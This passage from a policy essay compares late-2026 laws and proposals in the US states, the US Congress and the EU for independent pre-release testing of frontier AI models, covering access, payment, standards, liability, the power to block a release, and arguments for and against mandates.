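The SAFE AI Act would avoid many commercial conflicts of interest by using government staff, but it would depend on CAISI, which may not be ready. Placing teams inside every major developer would cost far more than the centre's current budget, and companies might wonder whether the evaluators' findings would change with the administration.

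Assessors also need criteria. New York's bill uses the developer's own framework, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government write safety standards. California's approach changed as SB 813 went through the legislature. The June version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission to write two sets of standards: a minimum for complying with state law and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceed it. In the final law, the agency convenes working groups to help identify standards. IVOs must show that they can assess risks and identify suitable measurements, which leaves much of the technical choice to them.

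### Access and payment

Under New York's bill, the verifier would get everything the developer had submitted to the state office, unredacted versions of its published safety documents, and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the job. The list doesn't mention the model. A verifier could argue that it needed access to the model to check a claim about it, but the developer could disagree, and the office's rules on access may not appear until July 2028. The EU Code is much more specific about access and time for tests before release. It also includes a commitment to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

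In most of these systems the developer pays. New York's bill would bar payment that depends on the verifier's findings, which would stop the most direct kind of pressure, but the developer could still switch verifiers the next year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions. Public money would help new evaluators start up, but developers would still choose between them unless the law also adopted something like the clearinghouse proposal.

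### Legal protection for passing

An early version of SB 813 offered developers some legal protection if private organisations designated by the Attorney General certified their AI models. If someone sued over an injury or damage that a certified model had caused, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff produced enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

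The reward would have given developers a reason to take part without forcing them to. But it would also have encouraged them to look for a lenient certifier, as happened with credit ratings. The legislature was right to drop the idea, at least until there are better tests and someone other than the developer picks the certifier.

EU developers get weaker protection. Signing the Code helps them show compliance, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them their own reasons to want thorough testing.

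### Stopping a release

An evaluator's bad result has the most effect when someone can act on it without the developer's agreement. In the EU, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release an advanced model until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

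New York's bill contains no such power and relies on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could face an EU fine of up to €1.5 billion, while New York's largest fine for a single violation would equal about half an hour of the company's sales.

Legal powers can also take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR's latest data suggest, the length of tasks that models can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

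### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has changed its position on mandatory testing more than once. In 2024 it expected the law to eventually require outside tests, but thought it was too early to know what the tests should be. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, by June 2026 Dario Amodei wanted frontier models to go through something like the safety checks for aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government would block or reverse the release of models that failed.

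Under a framework Anthropic published alongside the essay, developers would have six months from a law's passage to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. It could generally publish anything except confidential information. These terms are more generous to evaluators than the ones Anthropic reportedly sought in talks with them a few months later.

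The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was weaker. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web covered the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

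The rule on blocking deserves more criticism than the rule on state laws. Evaluators rarely produce the kind of evidence a court would need. No judge could find an imminent catastrophe based on METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic's draft would let a developer release a model, while the MONITOR Act would make it wait. A licensing system will sometimes hold back a safe model, but the developer has the best access to the evidence and should have to produce it.

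### The texts compared

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Outside assessment | Standard | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, but signing the Code is voluntary | Tests by independent evaluators for developers that sign, with two exemptions | The Code's methods, with risk limits that the developer sets | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
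| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 6 | Yearly audits of large AI companies | Audits cover safety practices | No approval step |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9 | Voluntary, with a register of auditors and state-designated IVOs | Working groups will help identify standards | None |
| New York A11636 | Sent to committee July 29 | Yearly report by a verifier | The developer's own framework | None |
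| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposal | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | IVOs | The conditions for a licence | The federal government, which must approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's October draft | Under revision by Anthropic | Evaluators, who need no licence | Imminent catastrophic risk, as the test for blocking a model | The government, if a court agrees |

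### New York's bill as a worked case

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell because the law gave employers so much discretion to decide whether it applied to them.

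The state bill would be harder to escape, because it applies to the company rather than to particular uses of a tool. It handles the most serious risks less well. Suppose one developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before every major release and the company gives its evaluators three weeks, while another's promises "appropriate" testing and the company gives them three days. The verifier would have to report the first company for breaking its promise, and the state could fine it, but the second would probably get a clean report.

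Developers would therefore have a reason to promise less. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the verifier to say where a framework needs more clarity and detail, but the developer wouldn't have to change anything. Bogen told CIO Dive that audits work best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. A framework the developer wrote for itself is a poor substitute for either.

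The verifier would compare the company's public statements about catastrophic risk with what it found, but it also wouldn't have to examine many everyday harms, such as discrimination or harm to children. This limit is reasonable for a law about frontier models, as long as nobody presents a clean report as a general verdict on the company.

Some of the bill's provisions would protect companies, and others would protect the public. It would exempt the full reports from the state's public records law. But the verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary within 60 days, and the Attorney General could read the unredacted report on request. The British parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report had no such right. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions to its published safety documents followed the law.

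Two changes would remove most of these weaknesses. The verifier should judge whether the framework is good enough, using a standard the developer didn't write. Outsiders should also test each major new model before release, as well as reviewing the company once a year.

### The arguments over mandates

Supporters of a mandate can point out that voluntary access ends easily, as UK AISI found when Anthropic declined to submit new models. The risk of losing access also affects what evaluators write. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters, whose article Lost Coast Outpost republished, that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A legal right of access would give evaluators less reason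 to please developers, but only if developers couldn't replace them.

A mandate would also help careful developers. A company that volunteers for a month of testing may fall a month behind a rival that doesn't, and a common rule removes this disadvantage. OpenAI has said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, probably partly because one national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. In a spring 2026 survey by the Carnegie Endowment, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require tests for advanced models.

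The most practical objection is that there are too few evaluators. Putting a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, into each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, about as many as METR employs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found that AI assurance was still fragmented and largely ad hoc. A sudden mandate would send much of the work to firms with little experience of frontier models, as the accord's deadline for hiring auditors may do. But evaluators won't hire and train people for work that might never come, and a law with a fixed start date would give them a reason to expand. New York's two-stage plan is a sensible way to do this, although 2029 is late.

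Critics also argue that the science is too immature to write into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that, besides the known problems of measurement, it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings, and there is little agreement about the key risks. The American Enterprise Institute concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

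This is a good argument against a fixed pass mark. A law that had named METR's tasks in 2025 would now require a test from which regulators learn little. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to admit qualified evaluators and let them publish, because that duty doesn't depend on any particular test. Regulators can also revise the details, and New York's bill would make the state office review its rules every year.

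Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer and an assessor can agree on a narrow scope, complete every agreed test and produce a favourable report that omits the main risk. Desai recommends that assessors disclose what they excluded and face independent quality review, as financial auditors do. Disclosure helps readers who already know what to look for. Quality review would probably do more, because the assessor would know that another expert might repeat the work.

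Opponents also worry about delay and cost. interface considers the cost of outside assessment minimal for the largest developers, and testing can start before a model is finished. Small companies can't absorb the cost as easily, and Desai, whose firm would earn the fees, concedes that an expensive process could exclude them. Lawmakers have mostly responded by basing duties on company size. The original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes, and California's 2025 frontier law applies its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

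Thresholds based on company size protect start-ups, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small developer could release a very capable model with public weights, and nobody could recall the copies. A threshold based on capability would cover that developer, but regulators would first need someone to test the model to find out whether it met the threshold.
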